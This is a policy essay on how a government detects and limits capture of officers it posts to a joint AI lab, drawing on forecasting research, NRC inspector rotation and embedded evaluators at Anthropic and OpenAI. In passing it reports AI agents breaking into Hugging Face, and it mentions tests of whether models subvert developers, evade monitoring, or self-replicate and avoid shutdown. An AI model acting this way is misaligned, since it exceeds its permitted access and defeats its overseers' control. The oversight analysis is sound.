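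Forecasts of AI accidents depend heavily on how the question is worded. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely AI is to cause an event by the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance at 62 per cent, the median superforecaster at 70 per cent and the public at 35 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the experts' median for 2050 was 1 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 5 per cent if it progresses rapidly.

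An officer whose estimate falls from 10 to 4 per cent may therefore just have started counting fewer things as accidents. Norvia could define an accident as a death, the theft of a model, or a model running outside the lab's control, in each case within the next twelve months. The definition is also the easiest part to manipulate. If the staff persuade the governments to count only events that kill someone, every estimate will be close to zero, which will hide any drift.

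Norvia can use a public measure of AI models' abilities. METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimates the longest software task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs to do it. The question of when that length will reach eight hours has a clear answer that the lab's staff don't control.

The value of speed is harder to quantify, but OpenAI found one way by asking its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its people. Norvia could similarly ask its officer how many weeks of delay she would accept to cut the chance of an accident from 10 to 9 per cent. If she said eight weeks when she arrived and one week a year later, her priorities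 have probably changed. She may have learned more about the effects of delay, but a change in how much risk she accepts is harder to justify as learning than a change in her estimate of the risk.

Norvia can record what its officer counts as evidence of safety by asking her to list, in advance, the results that would make her oppose a training run. In November 2026 OpenAI let four outside organisations assess its models from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will test. Two of these are that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use, and that monitoring would detect it if they planned to. The officer could write beside each such claim what would convince her that it was false. If she needs far stronger evidence to disagree with the staff in month eighteen than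 she did in month one, someone should ask her why.

### Where staff and outside forecasters differ

To spot drift, the government also needs to know what the lab's staff think. It could ask the lab to put the same questions to them anonymously. Staff may not be optimistic about AI. In September, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist was warning about the risks of AI that speeds up its own development and hoped for a slowdown. A delegate who worked beside him might become more alarmed too.

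Staff opinion also changes. According to OpenAI, the documented time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, and grew faster after the company responded to a July incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If an accident makes staff more worried and their opinion moves toward the delegate's, a single survey at the end of her tour would make her look captured by showing that they agree.

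Labs and outsiders differ most visibly on dates. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all the desk work in every occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert thought it 80 per cent likely that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

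The gap of about two decades comes partly from the definitions, because automating AI research is a much narrower achievement than automating all desk work. Incentives may also contribute, since a company that is raising money and hiring has reason to name an early date. But the company's staff have also seen models that most of the panel have not.

Outsiders disagree with one another too. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a survey in which 272 experts estimated a one in five chance that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. The Institute's experts gave a 0.08 per cent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress was slow, and 1 per cent if it was rapid. These estimates are for different events, but a government would get a very different impression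 of its delegates depending on which survey it used as the outside view.

Outsiders have also consistently underestimated what AI can do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters expected it in 2035 and experts in 2030. It happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent, according to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Across that question and three standard tests of AI models, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

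More recent forecasts have had similar trouble. At the end of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A comment under the post notes that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three different ones between them, so progress was less sudden than the percentages suggest. In the spring of 2026, the panel's experts predicted that METR's 80 per cent measure would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

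A delegate who believed in 2024 that AI was a year away from a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would have looked captured to anyone judging by outside forecasts from 2022. Those forecasters didn't underestimate progress in every field, since they expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did. But on AI capabilities, a delegate who moves toward the staff's dates has often been moving toward the truth. The staff's record on capabilities doesn't show whether they are equally good at estimating danger.

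### Sealed estimates

The delegate should write her first estimates before she visits the lab. If capture can set in within weeks, as one New York Fed supervisor claimed, a first estimate in month two would come too late. Estimates from before the posting also help distinguish the views she already held from those that changed at the lab, which most of the surveys of officials in Brussels couldn't do. She would then make new estimates after three months and every six months thereafter.

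For each question, she gives a number, a paragraph of reasons, and the evidence that would change her mind. She sends these to a body outside her chain of command, such as the national audit office, which keeps them sealed from the staff, the other delegates and her superiors until it makes a comparison. Otherwise she would have to defend her answers to the staff in casual conversation, and she might write what she thought her superiors wanted.

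Asking for an estimate only at the start and end of a tour would miss a lot. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland pushed back their expected date for general AI during 2025 and moved it earlier again in 2026. Someone who had checked only at the beginning and the end might have concluded that they hadn't changed their minds. The post tracks named forecasters because a group's average can move when its members change, even if nobody changes their opinion. For the same reason, when an officer leaves early, Norvia shouldn't treat her successor's first estimate as the next point in her series.

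Asking the delegate for one more estimate a year after she comes home would take little effort and would show whether the change lasted. Similar changes mostly didn't last among officials seconded to the European Commission. If her estimate of the chance of an accident rises back from 4 to 9 per cent without any bad news from the lab, evidence probably explains little of the earlier fall.

A delegate can defeat these checks by remembering that she wrote 10 per cent last time and writing 9. She may do this without meaning to deceive, because people like to be consistent. Asking thirty questions makes her old answers harder to remember. Asking for the same quantity in two forms, such as the chance of an accident in a year and the number of accidents to expect in a year at a hundred such labs, can reveal that she is only repeating an old number. It helps more not to penalise her when her estimates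 change, because a government that promoted delegates for stable estimates would soon have delegates who refused to learn.

### A comparison group at home

Norvia has five delegates, counting the one on the council. Before the tour, their average estimate of the chance of a serious accident within a year is 10 per cent. Norvia also finds five people at home with similar skills, say from its cybersecurity agency and its universities. It clears them to read the lab's papers and forbids them to discuss the lab with its staff or the delegates. Their average is also 10 per cent. The three officials who handle the delegates' reports can't be in this group, because they have read the delegates' accounts of the lab.

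Eighteen months later the delegates' average has fallen by 6 points to 4 per cent, while the home group's is 8 per cent. The documents alone seem to justify a fall of about 2 points, which leaves 4 points to explain. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences.

The home group's estimate gives odds of an accident of 1 to 11.5, and the delegates' estimate gives odds of 1 to 24. The home group would reach the delegates' odds if it learned of one more piece of evidence that was about twice as likely to be seen before a safe year as before an accident. Norvia can ask the delegates what that evidence was. The evaluations officer might answer that she watched the staff stop a training run on their own initiative when a monitoring system failed, and that nobody wrote it up. That is real evidence of the kind Norvia posted her there to collect. If she answers that everyone at the lab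 is very careful, Norvia learns only her opinion of her colleagues.

Norvia then gives the delegates' evidence to the home group, who estimate again. If they move from 8 to 5 per cent, about three of the four points look like justified learning. If they stay at 8, the evidence may be weak, or it may be hard to convey in writing. The lab's secrecy rules will make it harder to share the evidence. Under the terms that thezvi describes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. A resident officer learns most from conversations. Another rule in those terms is worth copying. The company may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

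The comparison can't detect informational capture. If the staff leave a failed test out of their papers, the omission will mislead both the home group and the delegates, and the 2-point fall that looked justified will be an error both groups share.

Five people are also too few to settle the matter, because opinions change for many reasons. When the Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, to place the likely impact of AI on a ten-level scale, 26 per cent of them moved by more than a whole level, some up and some down. Suppose that individual changes in Norvia's two groups typically differ from the group's average by 5 percentage points. With five people in each group, an observed gap of 4 points is then compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with anything from a true gap of 11 points to one of 3 points in the opposite direction. Norvia would need about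 25 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a true gap of 4 points.

A single delegate can also produce nearly the whole result. If the delegates had started at 30, 5, 5, 5 and 5 per cent and finished at 2, 5, 5, 4 and 4, their average would have fallen from 10 to 4, though four of them had hardly changed their minds. The five also talk to one another every week, so their answers count as fewer than five independent opinions.

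The twelve governments together might have 60 delegates. If each government gave its figures to a common statistician, that would be enough people to learn whether a posting at the lab tends to lower people's estimates. The governments would still not know whether the posting had captured Norvia's evaluations officer. The 4 points are a reason to ask her questions, and her answers are better evidence of whether she was captured than the number is.

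The staff could skew the comparison by writing papers that reassure the home group as well. Officials in the capital could skew it the other way by filling the home group with sceptics, which would make any delegate look captured. Norvia could limit this second risk by fixing the group's membership before anyone makes an estimate and publishing how it chose the members.

An AI forecasting system could be a cheap addition to the group, and socializing with the lab's staff can't influence its answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that such systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. They have done worse on conditional questions, such as how much more likely an accident would be if testing lasted two weeks, and those are the questions the council has to decide. Norvia would have to run the system on its own machines to protect the lab's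 papers, and it shouldn't use a model that the lab built.

### How little argument moved the forecasters

The delegates might say that the staff persuaded them with better arguments. Research on forecasters gives some reason to doubt that arguments alone change people's views that much.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, on threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Williams, writing with the Institute, counts 169 participants, including 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various subjects. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023), and later worked with the other group. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on it. Teams competed for cash prizes, and the Institute also rewarded arguments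 that others found persuasive. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the two groups should have been able to converge on good predictions, but for most risks they didn't.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 per cent chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 per cent and 0.38 per cent.

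One possible reason was that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments, so the Institute tried again with a small group and more time. In April and May 2023, it recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who thought it a serious possibility (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). For eight weeks they read background material, argued on an online forum, and held one-to-one calls every two weeks in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

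Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The sceptics' median went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's went from 25 to 20 per cent. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. One sceptic's estimate rose only because the original contained a typing error. Rosenberg and colleagues knew this because they asked for reasons along with the numbers, which is a good argument for Norvia to do the same.

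Small groups also give unstable results. The sceptics' median rose while their average fell from 0.54 to 0.46 per cent, so whether the group of 11 had become more worried depended on the statistic used.

Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. They also looked for cruxes, events by 2030 that would change their minds about the longer term. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics generally wanted demonstrations of danger, while the worried participants gave more weight to theory. For both groups, one of the most informative events was whether people they respected changed their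 minds.

So Norvia shouldn't readily accept that good arguments moved its delegates by 6 points. Evidence, events or the people around them may have done so. But the follow-up is weaker evidence about contact than about argument. The Institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and asked them about an outcome that nothing in the eight weeks could help settle. They met online, and none of them had to share an office with an opponent for the next two years. A resident officer's situation is different in all these respects, and her opinion is probably easier to change.

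The study should also make the officials at home less suspicious. Two groups of careful people understood each other, worked in good faith, and still ended up about 20 points apart. The delegates and the home group could likewise stay 4 points apart even if the delegates have not been captured and the home group is not ignorant.

A government could still pair a delegate with someone from the home group and have them agree in advance on a test result that would change both their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had done research jointly with their opponents whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no and 41 per cent said it was complicated. The answers were self-reported, but many scholars described a better understanding of when each side was right, which would be useful to Norvia even if neither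 person changed their mind.

### Scoring forecasts against events

Some disagreements resolve themselves, because the event happens or it doesn't. The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. On the Olympiad gold medal, the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent scores (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' 8.6 per cent scores 0.84. Both scores are very bad, though the experts' is slightly better.

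The score rewards honest forecasts. If the officer believes an event has a 30 per cent chance and says so, she can expect a score of 0.21. If she says 10 per cent to please the staff, she can expect a worse score, 0.25.

Suppose that Norvia scores her against the home group on four events during her first year:

| Event | Happened? | Officer | Her score | Home group | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
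| The next model matches experts on the lab's hacking test | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 40% | 0.36 |
| The next training run starts on time | No | 20% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Outside testers find a dangerous ability that the staff missed | Yes | 10% | 0.81 | 30% | 0.49 |
| An intruder gets into the lab's network | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.24 | | 0.31 |

She does better overall because she knows how the model is coming along and that the training run is behind schedule. But she does much worse on the one question about whether the staff would make a mistake. A captured delegate's record might often look like this, with good forecasts about what the lab will do and poor ones about where it is wrong. Norvia should score these two kinds of question separately, because a good average could hide this weakness.

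Four questions are too few to prove anything. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, on a different scoring scale. That difference was so small compared with the variation between questions that chance could easily have produced it. Norvia might need dozens of settled questions before a gap between its officer and the home group meant much.

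Scoring delegates on their forecasts does not work for the judgment that matters most, the chance of a serious accident. Suppose the true chance is 10 per cent a year. In nine years out of ten there is no accident, and a delegate who said 4 per cent scores better than one who correctly said 10. Ten years without an accident would happen 66 per cent of the time if the annual chance were 4 per cent and 35 per cent of the time if it were 10 per cent, so even that record would only about double the odds in favour of the lower figure.

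The tournament's results are evidence against trusting the accident estimate of whoever forecasts smaller things best. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between a participant's accuracy on them and that participant's view of the long-term risks. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend. Norvia should score those rules alongside its officer, since a delegate who can't beat them hasn't shown that being at the lab taught her to predict anything. The median of the tournament's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. If the council has to vote before anyone knows who is right, the median of all ten estimates is probably a better guide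 than either group's estimates alone.

The lab's staff can raise a delegate's forecasting score, deliberately or not. They decide when to run a test and when to announce the result, and a friendly engineer may tell her the result before she files her forecast. She should therefore file it before the test starts. She can also raise her average score by choosing easy questions, so her government should choose the questions and require her to answer all of them.

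### Reading the delegate's reports

Between estimates, the officials at home may find signs of capture in the delegate's reports by comparing them with the staff's papers and with her earlier reports.

Borrowed wording is one sign of capture, if the words imply a conclusion and aren't just technical vocabulary. If a delegate wrote "the later tests" in her first month and "the redundant tests" in her twelfth, she has adopted the staff's conclusion without arguing for it. Software can count the phrases her reports share with the staff's papers. The home group's summaries of the same papers provide a baseline for that count, because anyone who summarises a document copies some of it.

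Missing objections are more informative. If an officer raised three problems with each staff proposal in her first six months and none in the next six, there may be no problems left to raise, or she may have stopped looking for them. Norvia can compare her reports with the council's minutes. If four other governments objected to shorter testing and her report doesn't mention it, she has left out something her capital needed to know. Norvia can also have her write the best case against a proposal and show it, without her name, to someone who opposes the proposal. The forecasters in the 2023 follow-up could state views they rejected in terms their opponents accepted, so it's reasonable to expect the same of a delegate who has weighed the critics' case.

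Officials can count the requests a delegate makes on the lab staff's behalf, such as more money, a quicker vote or looser conditions, and compare them with those she brings to the staff from her government. CERN's delegates lobbied their own ministries and may have been right to, so a rising count is only a reason to judge each request on its merits.

A delegate who knows about these checks can evade all of them by rephrasing the staff's arguments, adding a token objection to the last paragraph of her reports, and letting the staff send their requests through another country's delegate. Officials can make this harder by checking a few reports at random and asking her to talk through the objections in person.

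An honest delegate can also look captured. If weeks three to six of testing repeat the first two, an officer who has worked this out will call them redundant, raise no objection to dropping them, and ask her capital to vote for the change. Her report would show every sign of capture. The officials should send her conclusion and data to the home group before judging whether she has been captured.

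## Choosing, posting and rotating delegates

Norvia's records may show that an officer's judgment has shifted, but they can't prevent this, and she may be halfway through her tour before they show anything. A government has more control over what it decides beforehand: whom it sends, where she works, how long she stays, who replaces her and what job she may take next. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to make all these decisions. Since 1978 it has kept its own inspectors at nuclear power plants to know the plants better and check the operators' claims itself. It has worried about the inspectors' objectivity from the start and has changed the limit on their stay five times.

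### Whom to send

CERN's members can send both an official and a scientist to its Council, so that each makes up for what the other lacks. Norvia also has a civil servant and an engineer, but the civil servant votes on the engineer's advice, so neither checks the other. The vote on testing would have been safer if the council delegate had also had a technical adviser who lived in the capital and had never worked at the lab.

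Resident officers need technical training, because without it they can do little at the lab except attend briefings. Officers with that training are hard to find. In *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, Callan (1997) told the NRC's commissioners that recent announcements of inspector jobs had drawn essentially no applicants from inside the agency. The NRC filled many posts with newcomers, a good number of whom had worked at nuclear plants. It often sent trainees to a site within six months of hiring them, and they finished qualifying on the job.

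Most people who can test an advanced AI model have worked for one of a few companies, or would like to. Norvia could accept former lab employees as delegates but not let them assess their own past work, or work that a recent boss still runs. This makes more sense than refusing everyone who has worked at a lab, which would exclude much of the available expertise. The gain from a full ban would also be small if the Dutch survey is a guide, since it found only a weak link between supervisors' years in finance and their loyalties.

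Shares are easier to deal with. The NRC publishes a list of nuclear companies whose securities its staff generally may not own, and 11 employees recently admitted owning some. In the cases it had finished, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, found no evidence that the employees had worked on matters involving those companies. A joint lab may have no shares, but delegates could still own shares in its suppliers. A delegate to EFAI who held shares in AMD, one of EFAI's private partners, would gain if the lab bought more AMD chips.

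Age and experience probably matter too. When Congress asked in 1980 how inspectors would stay objective, the NRC answered, among other things, that it chose mature and experienced people. Hooghe's result for the Commission's young recruits also supports this. The evidence is thin, but a government loses little by preferring an officer who has already overseen something else.

Norvia's sealed estimates can also help it choose delegates. If all the candidates put the chance of an accident at 2 per cent, the delegation will already agree with the staff when it arrives, and later tests for drift won't detect this. Norvia could include at least one candidate whose first estimate differs a lot from the others', but it shouldn't look for people who dislike the lab. The NRC defines objectivity as carrying out its programmes without bias toward or against a plant's operator, and an officer chosen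 for her hostility would fail that test from the start.

### Where they work

Before the NRC moved its inspectors to the plants, it ran a trial from 1974 to 1976 comparing five arrangements. Inspectors could travel from a regional office, live near a plant, work in it full time, staff it round the clock, or sit in the control room round the clock. The agency chose full-time work at the plant because it made better use of inspectors' time and compared well on competence and objectivity. It also planned to place at least two inspectors at every operating site and keep them in frequent contact with supervisors elsewhere, though at first it couldn't afford a second inspector at every site.

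Bank supervisors have had more doubts about permanent postings. In 2013 the OCC invited senior supervisors from other countries, including Australia, Canada and Singapore, to review its supervision of large and midsize banks. The reviewers warned that examiners who worked permanently in a bank's offices could be captured by it. The OCC responded in 2014 by expanding a group of specialists who compare the same kind of risk across all the large banks, and it planned to move some examiners out of the banks' buildings.

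The specialists make sense for banks, because an examiner who sees mortgage lending at fifteen banks can tell which one is taking unusual risks. A joint lab offers few such comparisons. An officer who moved out of the lab would lose her view of its work and gain little perspective unless other labs let her see theirs.

Moving out does not guarantee distance either, since managers who never live near a site can also be influenced. In August 2019, people from the nuclear industry asked some NRC managers in a private meeting to halt a series of experiments on violent electrical faults that can start fires. An NRC manager stopped the experiments the same day. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, this wasted about $437,000 on incomplete tests, and the agency later repeated them under essentially the same procedures. The managers may sincerely have thought the procedures were poor,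 but the agency's rules on private meetings prohibited such discussions. Limits on resident inspectors' tours of duty would not have prevented this meeting. Norvia should therefore record the lab's contacts with its ministers and the three officials in the capital, as well as with its officers.

Norvia could also have an officer spend three weeks a month at the lab and one in the capital, which would keep her close to the work while giving her colleagues who don't depend on it. She could spend the week in the capital at the national cybersecurity agency, for example, with people who aren't in the home comparison group. This is a guess, because the evidence that regular work with other overseers protects judgment comes mostly from auditors, but it would cost little more than train fares.

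### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 two AI companies promised something like a resident delegation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that independent evaluators would work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The case for this is similar to the NRC's. Outside testers had often received a model only shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests that late couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development, and that the risk often depends as much on a company's procedures as on the model.

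On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

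Most evaluators will get less than this. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in that tier.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague. But the team can't share its work with other METR researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This rule protects the company's secrets, but it also separates the six evaluators from the colleagues most able to tell them that they have begun to sound like Anthropic. Norvia's officers would be in the same position if the lab's secrecy rules stopped them from consulting experts at home. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners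 inside large banks, and admitted that the comparison was imperfect. As far as Clubic reports, it didn't mention that bank examiners had become the standard example of capture.

Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a lab should serve as its embedded evaluator. Their argument is reasonable, though they also compete for the work. A government avoids this conflict of interest by paying its own delegates.

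OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) under protocols that include cool-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Their stays are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit.

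OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms don't meet Altman's promise.

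These limits make cognitive capture unlikely, because people who stay for four months and talk only to an approved list of staff have little time or contact in which to change their views. They increase the risk of informational capture, since OpenAI helps choose who explains the data. That risk also depends on how freely staff talk to outsiders. Three employees lost their jobs at OpenAI in October, and two of them believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two said his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties.

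There is little evidence to judge the results by so far. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, but it had reviewed earlier reports without embedding anyone at the company. Apollo's four-month period can't end before March 2027. None of the published terms mentions recording the evaluators' views when they arrived, so even a successful pilot may not show whether working inside the company changed them.

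A government that owns a share of a lab can ask for more than a guest can. Norvia could insist that the statutes let its officers talk to any employee without permission, read internal messages about testing, and report anything to the capital. It could also insist that they forbid the lab from punishing staff who talk to delegates. These rights would have to exist before the lab opens, because once it has secrets and habits, the staff will have reasons, some of them good, to refuse.

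### What is known about limits on tours

The NRC's limit on its inspectors' tours has a long history:

| When | Longest tour | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and keeping inspectors |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Relocation was driving away experienced people |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look, and experience for other offices |
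| From 1998 | 7 years, at first as a pilot | To save $1.75 million |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts |

GAO, Congress's auditor, prompted the 1984 change. Its 1983 report, *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*, estimated that inspectors lost an average of $7,700 when the agency relocated them, because government allowances didn't cover the cost. The NRC hadn't yet forced anyone to move because it feared many would resign. GAO also found that inspectors typically needed one to two years to know a plant fully, so a limit of three to five years left them only a short time at full competence.

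Their solution was to let managers move an inspector whenever they saw a reason. This is cheaper and sounds more precise, but it relies on managers noticing that an inspector has lost her objectivity, even though they learn about the plant from her reports. By 1988 the NRC had returned to five years.

Few inspectors seem to have reached the five-year limit, and a plant was more likely to lose its inspector too early than to keep her too long. If every inspector had stayed for five years and arrivals had been spread evenly, the average time at a site would have been two and a half years at any moment. In November 1997 the average was 1.4 years for ordinary resident inspectors and 2.1 for senior ones. That year 39 of about 175 inspectors left the programme, twice as many as in 1994. Of the 17 who left the agency altogether, only one had retired.

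Callan wrote that the five-year policy appeared to have contributed to objectivity, but gave no measurement. When the NRC raised the limit to ten years, the commissioners ordered a later check of how the change affected recruitment and retention (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). The order doesn't mention checking whether inspectors in their ninth year still find as many problems. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042*, also explained his vote in terms of recruitment and retention. Inspectors have to live near their plants, and forcing them to move every seven years made the jobs hard to fill.

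The NRC has a yearly indicator called "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience", which turned red for 2025. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, attributed this to the government shutdown and expected it to recover. Since a shutdown can turn it red, the indicator presumably counts whether inspectors get experience beyond their own plants. That experience is sensible to encourage, but counting it doesn't measure how inspectors judge their own plants.

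A complaint to the agency's watchdog exposed another weakness. After a tour at one plant, an inspector spent several years as an engineer on matters involving the plant's operator, then became resident inspector at the plant next door, which the same company ran. The watchdog found that this broke no rule. In 2024 the NRC had allowed repeat tours at the same plant, even without a break, while keeping the seven-year limit on each tour. A government should count all the years an officer has dealt with the lab, in whatever job, or the limit will have little effect.

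Some agencies set no limit on how long staff stay at one site. The NRC compared itself with other agencies before extending its own limit, and NRC's *Benchmarking* reports that none of them was concerned about its employees' objectivity. Most of the Department of Energy's facility representatives stay at one site for their whole careers. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites, dropped its guideline of three to five years in 2022 because it judged that objectivity mattered less than keeping its posts filled. The case for having no limit would be stronger if any of these agencies had looked for drift. The NRC also had a reason to welcome the result, since it was short of inspectors.

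The best direct evidence comes from a different kind of inspection. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah, 2017) compared the findings of US Food and Drug Administration inspectors at medical product factories with later product recalls. Bad inspections predicted recalls, but less reliably when the same inspector kept returning to the same factory.

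The exact reason is unclear. The inspector may have come to like the managers, or to trust the factory because it had passed before. The managers may also have learned what she looks for and fixed only that, in which case her judgment would still be independent but she would miss the remaining problems. A new inspector would help in either case. However, the agency didn't assign inspectors at random, and a visit of a few days is more like the work of a council delegate than that of a resident officer.

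Bank supervisors have settled on similar periods without much evidence. American regulators generally replace the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years. The European Central Bank has supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014. The coordinator of each bank's supervisory team serves for three to five years and usually comes from a different country than the bank. The other team members also rotate, but not all at once.

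A strict limit on length of service can force out people who are hard to replace. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which checks that states have destroyed their stocks, normally employs staff, including inspectors, for no more than seven years in total. The limit was mainly meant to keep it from becoming a career bureaucracy and to open its posts to more nationalities, but it also applies to people with rare skills. Few people have handled mustard gas or nerve agents, and fewer gain that experience now that states have destroyed their declared stocks, so the organisation has had to make exceptions and bring former inspectors back. AI testers aren't that rare, but people who know how one particular lab trains its models will be.

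### A toy model of the best tour length

The argument so far is that an officer gains knowledge and loses independence. A simple model can show how the two might balance. It is an illustration with invented numbers, so it can't say what the right tour is for any real lab. Let an officer's usefulness after t years at the lab be

$$u(t) = \left(1-e^{-t/a}\right)e^{-t/b}$$

The first factor is the officer's knowledge, which starts at 0 and approaches 1. She has learned 63 per cent of what there is to learn after *a* years and 95 per cent after 3*a* years. The second factor is her independence, which starts at 1 and falls to 0.37 after *b* years. Because the two are multiplied, an officer who understands everything but only repeats the staff's views is as useless as one who understands nothing.

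If a is one year and b is six, her usefulness peaks at 0.62 just before the end of her second year. Norvia shouldn't bring her home then, because her successor would start from zero. It should look for the tour length T with the highest average usefulness:

$$U(T) = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T u(t)\,dt = \frac{1}{T}\left[b\left(1-e^{-T/b}\right) - c\left(1-e^{-T/c}\right)\right], \quad c=\frac{ab}{a+b}$$

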